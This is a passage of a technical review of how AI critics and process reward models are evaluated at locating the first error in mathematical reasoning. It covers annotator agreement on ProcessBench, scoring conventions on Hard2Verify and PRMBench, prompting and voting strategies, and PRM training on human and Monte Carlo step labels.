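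A test set may also overlap with a PRM's training data. Song and colleagues took their correct solutions from both the training and test portions of PRM800K, and researchers commonly train PRMs on the training portion. The training data for such a PRM may therefore include many of the unaltered steps, labeled as correct. When Zheng and colleagues trained their own PRM, they avoided a similar overlap by removing every PRM800K training example whose problem appears in ProcessBench.

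It is hard to say whether planted errors are easier or harder to find overall than natural ones, because the tests also differ in their problems, the models that wrote the solutions, and the length of the steps. A fair comparison would need natural and planted errors in solutions to the same problems, split into steps in the same way.

### When annotators disagree

Zheng and colleagues' annotators all had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an exam for the task. They still found the Olympiad problems difficult, and hesitated when they were unsure how to solve one. The researchers therefore gave them reference solutions but told them to check each step anyway. Critic models evaluated on the test set don't receive the reference solutions.

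Three annotators labeled each chain. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth, until three agreed. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers discarded the chain. They discarded about 30% of the chains, roughly 1,450, and kept 3,400.

The table shows how often annotators agreed on the remaining chains. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, gives the share of individual annotators' answers that matched the final label.

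| Problems | Sound chains, first three agreed | Flawed chains, first three agreed | Flawed chains, only three of five agreed | Flawed chains, average annotator matched the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.9% | 66.7% | 12.1% | 90% |
| MATH | 91.9% | 59.4% | 16.2% | 87% |
| OlympiadBench | 85.0% | 52.8% | 23.1% | 85% |
| Omni-MATH | 80.1% | 47.8% | 26.6% | 83% |

On flawed Omni-MATH chains, the first three experts agreed less than half the time, and more than a quarter of the labels were chosen by only three of five experts. A critic that gives the same answer as a dissenting expert gets no credit. By contrast, annotators agreed almost perfectly on the mechanical tasks of BIG-Bench Mistake.

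The 83% in the last row follows from the stopping rule. All the votes match the label when the first three annotators agree, 75% match when three of four agree, and 60% match when three of five agree:

0.478 × 1 + 0.256 × 0.75 + 0.266 × 0.6 ≈ 0.83.

The 83% figure is a generous estimate of a single expert's accuracy, because each expert's vote helped decide the label and the most disputed chains were removed. A critic can score higher, since a majority is usually more reliable than its individual members. But at that level it is hard to tell whether the critic has better mathematical judgement or matches this group's habits more closely.

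The agreement figures also leave out the discarded chains. The first three annotators agreed on about 66% of the chains that Zheng and colleagues kept, so they agreed on only about 46% of all the chains they labeled.

Discarding disputed chains makes the labels cleaner but probably removes many of the subtlest errors, which people most need help with. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded chains may involve especially hard problems. They also dropped chains that had a wrong final answer but that the experts agreed contained no error. These were fewer than 1% of cases and mostly Olympiad-level. If the reference answer was right, each contained an error that at least three experts had missed.

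Some of the discarded chains, though, may have been clearly wrong even if the experts disagreed about where the first error was. All five might agree that a chain is flawed, but two might choose step 3, two step 5 and one step 6. A critic that rejected this chain would be useful for filtering out bad solutions, but ProcessBench can't measure that because it excludes the chain.

The alternative is to keep disputed chains and relabel them. *ProJudge*'s annotators labeled a random subset of solutions more than once, and solutions with large discrepancies went back for new labels. This preserves difficult cases, but it can't reveal disagreements about solutions that only one person labeled.

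Pandit and colleagues had each chain graded and then reviewed in three rounds. Grading a chain took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took 63, or just over 500 hours for 200 chains. The annotators had the official solutions and could use the internet, Python, Mathematica and language models.

This procedure kept hard chains in the set, but it has its own weaknesses. Reviewers who start from an existing label may accept one they would not have chosen themselves, and the paper gives no agreement rate comparable to those for ProcessBench. The labels could also miss errors that the assisting language models tend to miss, which would favor critics that miss the same errors.

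### Right answers with wrong steps

ProcessBench shows why researchers can't get these labels by checking final answers. Among chains with the right final answer, the experts found an error in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The rate rose with problem difficulty for every model that wrote the chains. Of the 759 flawed Omni-MATH chains in the test, 259 reached the right answer, so an answer check alone would pass about a third of them.

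These percentages describe 2024 models, and stronger models may make fewer errors on the same problems. Hard2Verify can't show whether they do, because most of its problems have no short final answer. The figures are rough estimates even for the 2024 models, because Zheng and colleagues spread their sample across stronger and weaker models and discarded disputed chains. Annotators disagreed more about flawed chains than sound ones, so discarding disputed chains may have lowered the error rates.

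The percentages also don't show how serious the errors were. The experts counted missing justifications as errors but did not record error types. Under these rules, a model that guesses an Olympiad answer from a pattern without proving it has made an error, even if every sentence it wrote is true. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, few errors undermined the main argument, but the sample is too small and its chains too different from ProcessBench's to tell whether the same is true there.

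### Steps that rest on an earlier error

ProcessBench's labels stop at the first error, but a test that labels every step needs a rule for the steps after it. Hard2Verify counts any step that depends on an earlier error as wrong. The annotators' instructions give the example of a solution where step 1 is 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 adds 5 to get 8. Both steps are wrong, even though 3 + 5 is 8. Pandit and colleagues took this rule from mathematics competitions, where a solution has to be correct throughout to earn full marks. Under this rule, steps 2, 3 and 4 of the cosine chain would all be wrong.

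The published percentages imply that 158 of the 200 chains in Hard2Verify are flawed and that these contain 780 incorrect steps, or about five each. About four in five incorrect steps therefore come after the first error. A critic that starts flagging errors two steps late can still label most of the incorrect steps correctly, so it may score well over all steps even though it cannot locate the first error. Pandit and colleagues report a separate score for identifying the first error, which is the one to compare with ProcessBench.

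Omissions need a convention too, because no step contains the missing case. Under the instructions, annotators mark the conclusion as wrong if the proof as a whole leaves out a case. If the gap is in an intermediate result, they mark the step that states that result. A critic might reasonably flag the step where the author model divided the problem into cases, but it would get no credit.

*AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about sound recordings, has a more detailed rule. A step after an error counts as correct if it does not rely on the false claim, or if it retracts or corrects that claim. A step that relies on the claim gets the same error type as the original mistake. Step 3 of the cosine chain would count as an inherited error, because it uses the false result from step 2 to reach cos 28°. The rule credits chains that correct their own errors, but annotators have to decide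 what each step depends on, which gives them more to disagree about.

### Comparing scores across tests

In PRMBench and Hard2Verify, a "positive" is a correct step, so a true positive rate of 95% means that the critic accepts 95% of correct steps. Jia and colleagues use the opposite convention, under which the same rate would mean that the critic detects 95% of flawed chains. A critic that accepts everything has a true positive rate of 100% under the first convention and 0% under the second.

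F1 scores are just as hard to compare, because the same name can cover different tasks. Pandit and colleagues' "Balanced F1" is the same as location F1 when they apply it to locating the first error, but they also use it for labeling individual steps and for judging whole chains.

Song and colleagues use another measure, PRMScore, which combines two ordinary F1 scores, one for correct steps and one for incorrect steps. In their results, it equals the average of the two. About 84% of the steps in PRMBench are correct, so a critic that accepts every step gets an F1 of about 92% on correct steps and 0 on incorrect ones, which gives a PRMScore of about 46. Its location F1 would be 0.

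Both papers also quote a misleading chance level. Song and colleagues give random guessing a PRMScore of 50 and say that some models do worse. But labelling each step by coin flip would give an F1 of about 63% on correct steps and 24% on incorrect ones, which averages to about 43. The lowest overall score in their main results is 47.0, so all of those models do better than random guessing.

The mistake is larger in Hard2Verify. Pandit and colleagues define a random guesser as one that is right on 50% of sound chains and 50% of flawed ones. That makes sense for a yes-or-no judgement about a step, but a guesser that has to name the exact step will rarely be right on a flawed chain. Suppose it answers "no error" half the time and otherwise picks a step at random. The chains average 9.3 steps, so its accuracy is 50% on sound chains and about 0.5 / 9.3, or 5.4%, on flawed ones. Its location F1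 is then

2 × 0.5 × 0.054 / (0.5 + 0.054) ≈ 0.10.

Random guessing would therefore score about 10%, and several models that the paper describes as worse than guessing score well above that. A guesser that knew where errors usually occur could score somewhat higher than 10%, but still far below 50%.

Hard2Verify has only 42 sound chains, so each one changes a critic's accuracy on them by 2.4 percentage points. The figures for PRMs are even less reliable. Pandit and colleagues chose each PRM's score threshold using 100 of the test's 200 chains, and their percentages for four of the six PRMs fit a set of 18 sound and 82 flawed chains. This suggests that they scored those four on only half the test, though they don't say which half. If it was the half they used to choose the thresholds, those scores are probably too high.

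## Prompting a general-purpose model to find the error

The simplest critic is an ordinary language model prompted to find the first wrong step. This takes no training, so anyone can use a new model as a critic as soon as it is released. The user still has to decide whether to ask for only the index of the first wrong step or a verdict on every step, how strict the critic should be, how much reasoning to allow, and whether to run the prompt once or many times.

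Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, report the most recent scores, from April 2026. They asked models to judge whole proofs of Olympiad problems as correct or incorrect, but not to say where the error was. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an average balanced accuracy of 87.7%. Balanced accuracy is the plain average of a critic's accuracy on sound chains and on flawed ones, so a critic that always gives the same verdict gets 50%.

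On ProcessBench, in December 2024, GPT-4o had an average location F1 of 61.9 and the reasoning model o1-mini had 87.9. Both models scored lower on harder problems. GPT-4o fell from 79.2 on grade-school problems to 53.5 on Omni-MATH, and o1-mini fell from 93.2 to 82.4. On Hard2Verify, in October 2025, GPT-5 scored 69.7 at locating errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, scored 2.5. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are more useful for understanding how prompted critics fail than for estimating how well the best one would do today.

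### How weak critics fail

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 2.5 because it accepted almost everything. It accepted 41 of the 42 sound chains in Hard2Verify and located 2 of the 158 first errors. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step instead, strong critics differed from weak ones mainly in how many errors they caught. Llama accepted 98.4% of the correct steps and flagged 10.1% of the incorrect ones, GPT-4.1 accepted 98.2% and flagged 14.1%, and GPT-5 accepted 94.4% and flagged 78.7%.

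Papers often give only balanced accuracy and location F1 in their main results, which hides the direction of a critic's mistakes. A reader can recover the two accuracies behind them. Write B for balanced accuracy and F for location F1. With a and b as the accuracies on flawed and sound chains, B = (a + b)/2 and F = 2ab/(a + b), so ab = BF. The two accuracies are then

B ± √(B(B − F)).

Claude Sonnet 4 had a balanced accuracy of 53.45% and a location F1 of 39.30 on Hard2Verify, which gives

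0.5345 ± √(0.5345 × 0.1415) ≈ 0.5345 ± 0.2750,

or about 81% and 26%. The formula treats a and b alike, so it can't show which is which. Pandit and colleagues' appendix settles the matter: Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 81% of the sound chains and located the error in 26% of the flawed ones.

Some weak critics fail in the opposite way, by rejecting sound chains. In Zheng and colleagues' results for the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct located 32.0% of the errors but accepted only 0.8% of the sound chains. Its location F1 was 1.6, close to the 2.5 that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored on Hard2Verify, even though the latter accepted nearly every flawed chain. A supervisor would notice constant false alarms sooner than missed errors.

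Many of the errors that weak critics miss are gaps in an argument. Pandit and colleagues looked at chains that ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B had misjudged. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated two expressions as equal in general after showing it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B accepted both steps, in which everything written was plausible but part of the argument was missing.

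Pandit and colleagues also observe that the models that catch the most errors tend to be those that can solve the hardest problems, and suggest that catching errors may require some ability to solve problems. This is compatible with Srivatsa and colleagues' finding that whether a model can solve a particular problem is a weak predictor of whether it can find the error in someone else's solution to it.

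### An index or a verdict on every step

Researchers usually ask the model directly for the index of the first erroneous step. Alternatively, they ask it to label every step correct or incorrect in one response, and take the first step labelled incorrect as the answer. Pandit and colleagues compared the two formats on 23 prompted models. Labelling every step raised location F1 for 12 models and lowered it for 11. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most among the commercial models, from 52.5 to 62.8, while Seed-OSS-36B dropped from 45.2 to 33.6.

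The researchers suggest that labelling every step makes a model inspect each one more closely, which helps if the model is capable enough. But splitting the scores into their two parts suggests another explanation. The table uses the formula above to calculate the share of errors located when the critic labels every step.

| Critic | Index only: sound accepted / error located | F1 | Every step: sound accepted / error located | F1 |
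|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.6% / 62.7% | 69.7 | 85.7% / 67.7% | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4% / 52.5% | 52.5 | 81.0% / 51.3% | 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 52.4% / 39.9% | 45.3 | 90.5% / 42.4% | 57.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.0% / 26.0% | 39.3 | 97.6% / 24.1% | 38.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 88.1% / 30.4% | 45.2 | 97.6% / 20.3% | 33.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9% / 12.0% | 21.3 | 97.6% / 6.3% | 11.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher when it labelled every step than when it gave only the index, because it accepted 34 of the 42 sound chains instead of 22. It located about as many errors either way, 81 of the 158 with every step labelled and 83 with only the index. Of the 23 models, 19 accepted more sound chains when they labelled every step, while the share of errors located rose for ten and fell for thirteen. Labelling every step mostly made models more likely to accept a chain, which helped those that had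 been raising many false alarms and hurt those that already accepted too much.

The wording of the prompts may be the cause. The instruction in the index prompt to "identify the first incorrect step" implies that there is one, and −1 appears only later. The question in the other prompt, whether each step is correct or incorrect, doesn't imply an error. Nobody has tested this explanation by rewording the index prompt, and with only 42 sound chains, some of the changes could be due to chance.

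Verdicts on every step also show how often a critic rejects a flawed chain for the wrong reason. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected 93 of the 158 flawed chains but named the right step in only 38 of them. GPT-5 rejected 148 and named the right step in 107. Claude Sonnet 4 would therefore be much more useful for filtering out bad solutions than its 24% accuracy at locating errors suggests, but when it rejected a flawed chain, the step it flagged was usually the wrong one.

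### How strict the prompt should be

Naik and colleagues' study is the most thorough comparison of prompts. They tested two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each at low and high reasoning effort, and four smaller open models, GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion parameters) and Qwen3.5 (35 and 122 billion). The proofs came from three existing collections, IMO-GradingBench, ProofArena and ProofBench. Language models had written the proofs and human experts had graded them. Two of the collections used a scale from 0 to 7, on which the researchers counted only a 7 as correct.

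The three prompts were IMOBench, ProofBench7pt and GIMO, and none included a reference solution. The IMOBench prompt has few instructions beyond the question of whether the proof is logically sound and reaches the right answer. ProofBench7pt has the model grade by a rubric, and GIMO requires a strict check of each step.

Averaged over the three prompts and three collections, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, which fits on a well-equipped workstation, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models of early 2026, run at low effort. But the small models were much less consistent. Naik and colleagues asked for each verdict three times and counted how often all three agreed, and on this measure the small models trailed the commercial ones by up to 25 points. A consistent critic can still be wrong, but low consistency means that the verdict on a given proof depends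 partly on luck.

On average, the small models missed errors in 13.3 percentage points more of the flawed proofs than the commercial models did, but the two groups' false alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points.

GIMO, the strict prompt, brought misses close to zero for most models, but it also made them reject many sound proofs. Balanced accuracy for GPT-5.2 at high effort fell by 27.3 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model checking one step at a time may overlook justification for that step elsewhere in the proof. A strict prompt can also simply make a model more likely to reject any proof, which reduces misses even if the model is no better at finding errors.

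Each model's score is an average over prompts in which GIMO counts for a third, and GIMO hurt one of the strongest models most. The gap of about 11 points between small and large models may therefore be smaller than it would be if each model had a prompt that suited it.

How strict a critic should be also depends on the labels. Naik and colleagues count a proof that earned 6 out of 7 as flawed, although it usually has only a small slip that a reader might forgive. When they counted such proofs as correct, the scores of most models shifted. Anyone writing a critic prompt should first decide whether a 6 is acceptable, because one prompt can't fit both standards.

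### Copying the flaw or repairing it

Naik and colleagues read the reviews in which models had accepted flawed proofs and found two patterns in all the models. In the first, the critic repeats the flawed reasoning word for word and labels it valid. GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, accepted a proof that combined inequalities in an invalid way, without checking the step further. In the second, the critic identifies a gap in the proof and fills it. When a proof had an incomplete case analysis, the same model made up the missing justification and then labeled the proof correct.

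A critic could fail on the cosine chain in either way. It might copy the flaw, repeating that cosine is symmetric about 180° and writing cos θ = cos(180° − θ). Or it might assume that the author meant cos(360° − θ) and accept the step. The second habit is hard to train away entirely, because good readers of mathematics routinely fill in small gaps. It can be difficult to tell which gaps the author had to fill.

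*ProofGrid*, a set of 15 tasks on writing, checking and completing formal proofs, provides some indirect evidence that the surrounding argument affects a model's judgement. Its proofs use a tiny formal language, so a program can check them and identify the first substantive error. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, ran 24 models on the tasks and found that models often write proofs containing a bad inference that they reject when they see it by itself. The evidence is indirect because this finding is about writing proofs rather than reviewing them, though a critic that retraces an argument is doing something close to writing it again.

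Naik and colleagues next tested whether GPT-OSS-120B could find the missed errors with better prompts. They took 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, 140 of them flawed. The collection does not mark where the errors are, so they had GPT-5 Mini describe the error in each flawed proof using the correct proof and the grading rubric, and they checked 15 of the descriptions themselves. They then had Claude Code, a programming agent, write and revise prompts to maximize the number of proofs for which at least one prompt led GPT-OSS-120B to the described error. They queried GPT-OSS-120B a second time to judge whether the error it had found matched the description.

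The search produced 12 prompts. Together, they led the model to 137 of the 140 errors (the paper's introduction gives a slightly lower count). With the best single prompt, which tells it to presume the proof is incorrect, the model found 108. Some of the other prompts are narrow. One has the model look only for conclusions that don't follow from their premises, and another has it try to disprove each lemma with a small counterexample. The model's verdicts often differed between prompts, and two prompts led to opposite verdicts on 51% of the proofs.

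The most inventive prompt, Proof Repair, tells the model to act as an editor and work out what would have to change for the proof to be valid. If the model can name specific changes, the verdict is "incorrect". The prompt thus uses the model's tendency to repair proofs. In the example of the incomplete case analysis, the model with this prompt identified the missing case as a defect instead of supplying it without comment.

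GPT-OSS-120B found the error in 137 of the 140 proofs with at least one of the 12 prompts. This shows that the model can find these errors, but it isn't the accuracy of a usable critic, because a supervisor with 12 conflicting reviews would not know which to believe. The researchers also tuned the prompts on these same 140 proofs, and they used GPT-5 Mini to describe the errors and GPT-OSS-120B itself to judge whether it had found them. On sound proofs, the strictest prompts raised false alarms up to 37.3% of the time.

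### Longer reasoning or more votes

A critic can use more computation by reasoning for longer before its verdict or by giving several verdicts and taking a vote. Pandit and colleagues compared the two methods on labelling every step in Hard2Verify. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased F1 from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B and from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B. GPT-5's score rose by 12.3% relative to its low-effort score.

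To test voting, Pandit and colleagues collected 32 low-effort reviews of each chain from gpt-oss-20B, drew between 4 and 16 of them at random, and took the majority verdict on each step. Using more reviews hardly changed the score. They suggest that checking steps is sequential, so thinking longer about each step helps more than adding hurried judgements. They tested voting only with this model.

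On ProcessBench, however, voting helped. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) compares four ways of using a model as a critic: one call for the whole chain, a vote over eight such calls, one call for each step, and a vote over eight calls for each step. In the per-step versions, each call includes the problem and the chain up to the step being judged. The chains average 7.6 steps, so the second and third methods each take about eight calls per chain, and the fourth takes about 60. The table gives the average location F1.

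| Critic | One call | Vote over 8 | One call per step | Vote over 8 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

All four are open models that reason at length before answering, and none was trained as a critic. That reasoning accounts for a large part of their scores. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a conventional model of the same size as three of them, scored 45.0 with one call. Calling a model once per step gave a higher average score than voting for every model in the table, but it was not always better on the grade-school problems, where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 83.9 with one call and 80.3 with one call per step. Tyen and colleagues found that GPT-4 raised more false alarms when it checked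 each step separately, and the same thing may have happened here. Even the 60-call versions scored below o1-mini, which reached 87.9 with a single call.

Voting helped in one experiment and not in the other partly because of how majorities work. Pandit and colleagues used yes-or-no votes on single steps, and a majority of such votes exaggerates whatever the model tends to do. If one review flags a certain false step 30% of the time, a majority of nine independent reviews will flag it only about 10% of the time. If one review flags it 70% of the time, the majority will flag it about 90% of the time. Voting therefore makes the model more likely to catch easy errors and more likely to miss hard ones. These two effects can easily cancel on a difficult test with hurried reviews.

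A vote over step indices can find the error even when most reviews are wrong. If 40% of the reviews name the right step and no other step gets as many votes, the right step wins. In Zheng and colleagues' results, QwQ-32B-Preview located 37.8% of the OlympiadBench errors with a single answer and 61.4% with a vote over eight. Voting can still fail when the reviews share a bias. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct accepted 17.1% of the error-free grade-school chains with a single answer but only 6.2% with a vote over eight, because most of its answers named an error.

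The reviews also differed in length. The votes on ProcessBench came from models reasoning at their usual length, while those on Hard2Verify came from a model at its lowest reasoning setting. No experiment has varied review length, the kind of vote and chain difficulty separately, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

### Twelve calls with varied prompts

Voting works better if the reviews contain different mistakes, and asking different questions is a natural way to achieve this. Naik and colleagues built their final critic on this idea. The 12 prompts from their first search were too strict to use directly, so they ran a second search for the set of prompts and voting rule with the highest balanced accuracy on the 200 proofs. They then used another 400 proofs to choose among the best candidates.

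The resulting critic makes 12 calls. Five use the same general grading prompt, which asks for a score from 0 to 7 and accepts only a 7. The other seven use different prompts:

- one looks for the first wrong step;
- one argues against the proof as a sceptical professor, but must ignore trivial gaps;
- one compares what the problem asks for with what the proof establishes;
- one lists every claim and decides whether any flaw is fatal or minor;
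- one checks the conditions of each theorem used;
- two apply standards that depend on the branch of mathematics.

The critic accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 calls accept it. The final set of prompts does not include Proof Repair, and several prompts in the set instruct the model to overlook minor faults.

The rule favors rejection, because five of the 12 calls are enough to reject a proof. The general prompt also has a lot of influence, because it is used for five of the calls. If all five reject the proof, it fails regardless of the other results. If all five accept it, five of the seven specialized calls must reject it for the proof to fail, so a single specialized call that finds a real but obscure error can't stop the proof.

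On ProofBench, this critic raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% with its best single prompt to 85.2%, and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. The other open models also improved, although the researchers had tuned the prompts only on GPT-OSS-120B.

Two further tests show that the variety mattered. In the first, the researchers merged all the prompts into one long prompt and called the model once. This did about as well as the original single prompt, so a longer list of things to check was not enough. In the second, they repeated the best single prompt 12 times and chose the voting threshold that gave the best result on the test itself, which should have favored this version. It was still less accurate and less consistent than the varied prompts, so the lean towards rejection can't explain the whole gain.

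Naik and colleagues' explanation is that 12 answers to one prompt tend to be right or wrong together. When the model's verdict on a proof is borderline, it is borderline in all 12 answers, so their total can fall above the threshold in one run and below it in the next. Answers to different prompts are less correlated, so their total varies less between runs. This fits Pandit and colleagues' finding that up to 16 reviews from one prompt added almost nothing. The comparison is loose because one study combines votes on whole proofs and the other combines votes on steps, but the repeated-prompt test supports the same explanation within a single study.

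On a subset of 400 proofs, Qwen3.5-35B did better with the 12 calls at its ordinary setting than with a single call at high reasoning effort, while GPT-OSS-120B had better balanced accuracy with the single high-effort call. Combining the 12 calls with high reasoning effort gave the best results.

The paper concludes that proof checking does not require the strongest models, which is fair on balanced accuracy but less so on missed errors. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with the 12 calls missed 14% of the flawed proofs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 at high effort. Its balanced accuracy was competitive because it also had the lowest false alarm rate of the critics compared, again 14%. For a supervisor who mainly wants to catch errors, missing nearly three times as many is a large difference. The result for GPT-OSS-120B may also be too favorable, since the researchers had tuned the prompts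 on at least a fifth of the proofs in that collection.

Naik and colleagues score only the verdict on the whole proof, so these results don't measure how well a prompt locates the error. The prompts that look for the first wrong step do name one, but 12 reviews that reject the same proof could name 12 different steps. Pandit and colleagues' results suggest that even a strong critic often rejects a flawed chain while naming the wrong step.

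### Checking the flags by hand

Most people who use a critic don't have expert labels for their own chains. At best they know whether the final answer is right, so they may treat every flag on a chain with a right answer as a false alarm. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* checks how often such flags are false alarms. The paper examines the first step that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B flagged in each of 90 Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct solutions with right answers. A flagged step counts as an error if it contains a clear logical or mathematical mistake, or an unjustified claim that could be false.

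By that standard, 40 of the 90 flagged steps (44.4%) contained genuine errors. In one problem, a circle of radius 4 touches the y-axis at the origin and a circle of radius 10 touches the x-axis there, and the task is to find the slope of the line through their two intersection points. The solution finds both points, (0, 0) and (200/29, 80/29), but then discards the origin, claiming that the circles don't meet there. Both circles pass through the origin, so the critic was right to flag the step, even though the final answer was correct.

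The other 50 flags were false alarms on correct reasoning, harmless assumptions or text that wasn't reasoning. Treating a right answer as proof of sound reasoning would therefore have overstated this critic's false alarms by 80%, but more than half of its flags were still false alarms. The sample covers one small critic, and the researchers graded the flags themselves. It also includes only chains with right answers, where errors are rarer, so a larger share of the critic's flags would probably be correct on chains with wrong answers.

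## Training a process reward model on step labels

A PRM learns what an error looks like from chains with labeled steps, whereas a prompted critic relies on its instructions and general training. A basic PRM is a language model with a small classifier attached, and it scores every step in one reading of the chain, without generating text. The classifier is easy to build, but good labels are hard to get. Checking a step takes expertise and time, and the easiest substitute measures something slightly different from correctness.

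### From step scores to a location

Researchers usually build and use a PRM in four stages:

1. They sample chains from an author model and label each step, usually stopping at the first error.
2. They mark the end of each step, often with nothing more than the blank line that is already there.
3. They train a language model to give, at each mark, the probability that the step just finished is correct.
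4. They choose a threshold and take the first step of a new chain that scores below it as the first error.

The third stage needs little change to the model. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to predict a single token after each step, which let them use an ordinary language-model training pipeline. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) replaced the layer that predicts the next word with two small layers that output one number. Both models read from left to right, so a step's score depends only on the problem and the chain up to that step. A contradiction in step 4 that exposes a mistake in step 2 therefore cannot affect step 2's score.

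Let r<sub>t</sub> be the score of step t, and let c<sub>t</sub> be its label, 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss

L = −Σ<sub>t</sub> [c<sub>t</sub> log r<sub>t</sub> + (1 − c<sub>t</sub>) log(1 − r<sub>t</sub>)].

Confident mistakes increase the loss most. A score of 0.6 on a wrong step adds about 0.9, and a score of 0.99 adds about 4.6.

If the labels stop at the first error, in step k, the sum has one term for each correct step before it and one for the error. It is then exactly −log P(k), where

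P(k) = (1 − r<sub>k</sub>) × r<sub>1</sub> × r<sub>2</sub> × … × r<sub>k−1</sub>

is the probability that the scores imply for a first error at step k. The probability of no error is the product of all the scores. Training on labels that stop at the first error therefore amounts to training the model to put as much probability as possible on the right location.

Take a chain of four steps, numbered from 1, with scores 0.95, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4:

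| First error | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Step 2 | 0.95 × 0.1 | 0.095 |
| Step 3 | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.60 |
| Step 4 | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.15 |
| No error | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.10 |

Step 3 is the most probable location, and a threshold of 0.5 also selects it. A threshold of 0.25 would accept the chain, and one of 0.92 would select step 2. The two rules can also give different results. If all four steps scored 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 would accept the chain, although the scores imply only a 13% chance that the chain is sound and a 40% chance of an error in step 1.

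Choosing a good threshold for flagging errors requires chains with known errors. Zheng and colleagues chose one shared threshold using a single part of ProcessBench. Even a PRM trained without human labels usually needs a few to set its threshold.

### Human labels and PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues built the best-known set of human labels, PRM800K. It has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions that one fine-tuned version of GPT-4 wrote for 12,000 MATH problems. To make better use of the labelers' time, the researchers mostly showed them solutions that their current best PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The PRM must have rated at least one step incorrectly in each of these solutions. The researchers retrained the PRM several times during collection and used it to choose the next batch of solutions to label.

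"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested the PRM with best-of-N selection, which samples N solutions to a problem, keeps the one with the highest score, and checks its final answer. A solution's score was the product of its step scores. This product is the "no error" probability in the table above. Choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM picked one with the correct answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM's lead over both grew as N increased.

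The PRM also did best on 234 questions from science and mathematics exams that were too recent for GPT-4 to have seen. When each method chose from 100 solutions per question, the PRM was right on 72.9% of questions, the outcome reward model on 63.8%, and the majority vote on 61.3%. The PRM's lead over the outcome reward model was smallest on the AMC mathematics competitions, where it scored 53.2% to the outcome model's 49.1%.

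These comparisons don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The outcome model had 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, about ten times as many as the PRM, whose solutions were mostly persuasive but wrong. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM replaced the human labelers. They trained small models on identical solutions with three kinds of label: the large PRM's judgment of each step, its judgment of the whole solution, and a check of the final answer. Models trained on step judgments selected solutions best at every amount of data. Those trained on whole-solution judgments came second, ahead of answer checking, probably because the large PRM could reject solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. The researchers also estimated that labeling persuasive wrong solutions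 instead of random ones reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of about 2.6.

PRM800K has given less impressive results when other models write the solutions. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on it and used it to choose among eight solutions by a Qwen model. The choice was right 64.9% of the time on average, while a majority vote reached 66.2%. One likely reason is that the Qwen solutions looked different from those in the training data, whereas Lightman and colleagues' PRM ranked solutions by the same model that had written its training solutions. Zhang and colleagues' PRM also had far fewer solutions to choose from, and Lightman and colleagues' PRM had its largest lead when it chose from many.

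### Monte Carlo labels

A cheaper method labels steps using the answer key instead of a human labeler. In *MATH-SHEPHERD*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) cut a solution after a given step and had a language model, the "completer", finish it several times. The step's hard label was "correct" if any completion reached the right answer, and its soft label was the share that did.

Suppose a completer finishes the cosine chain eight times from the end of step 1, where cos 568° has correctly become cos 208°, and six completions reach 152. Step 1's soft label is 0.75 and its hard label is "correct". Step 2 wrongly gives cos(−28°), so most completions from there will reach 28. If all eight do, step 2's soft label is 0 and its hard label is "wrong", which matches the human annotators' label.

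Wang, Li and colleagues labeled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems in this way, with eight completions per step. When the resulting PRM picked one of 256 solutions by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, its pick was correct on 44.5% of MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for a majority vote. It also picked correct solutions more often than a PRM trained on PRM800K. The researchers attributed this to their dataset being four times as large and to the mismatch between GPT-4's solutions and Llama's.

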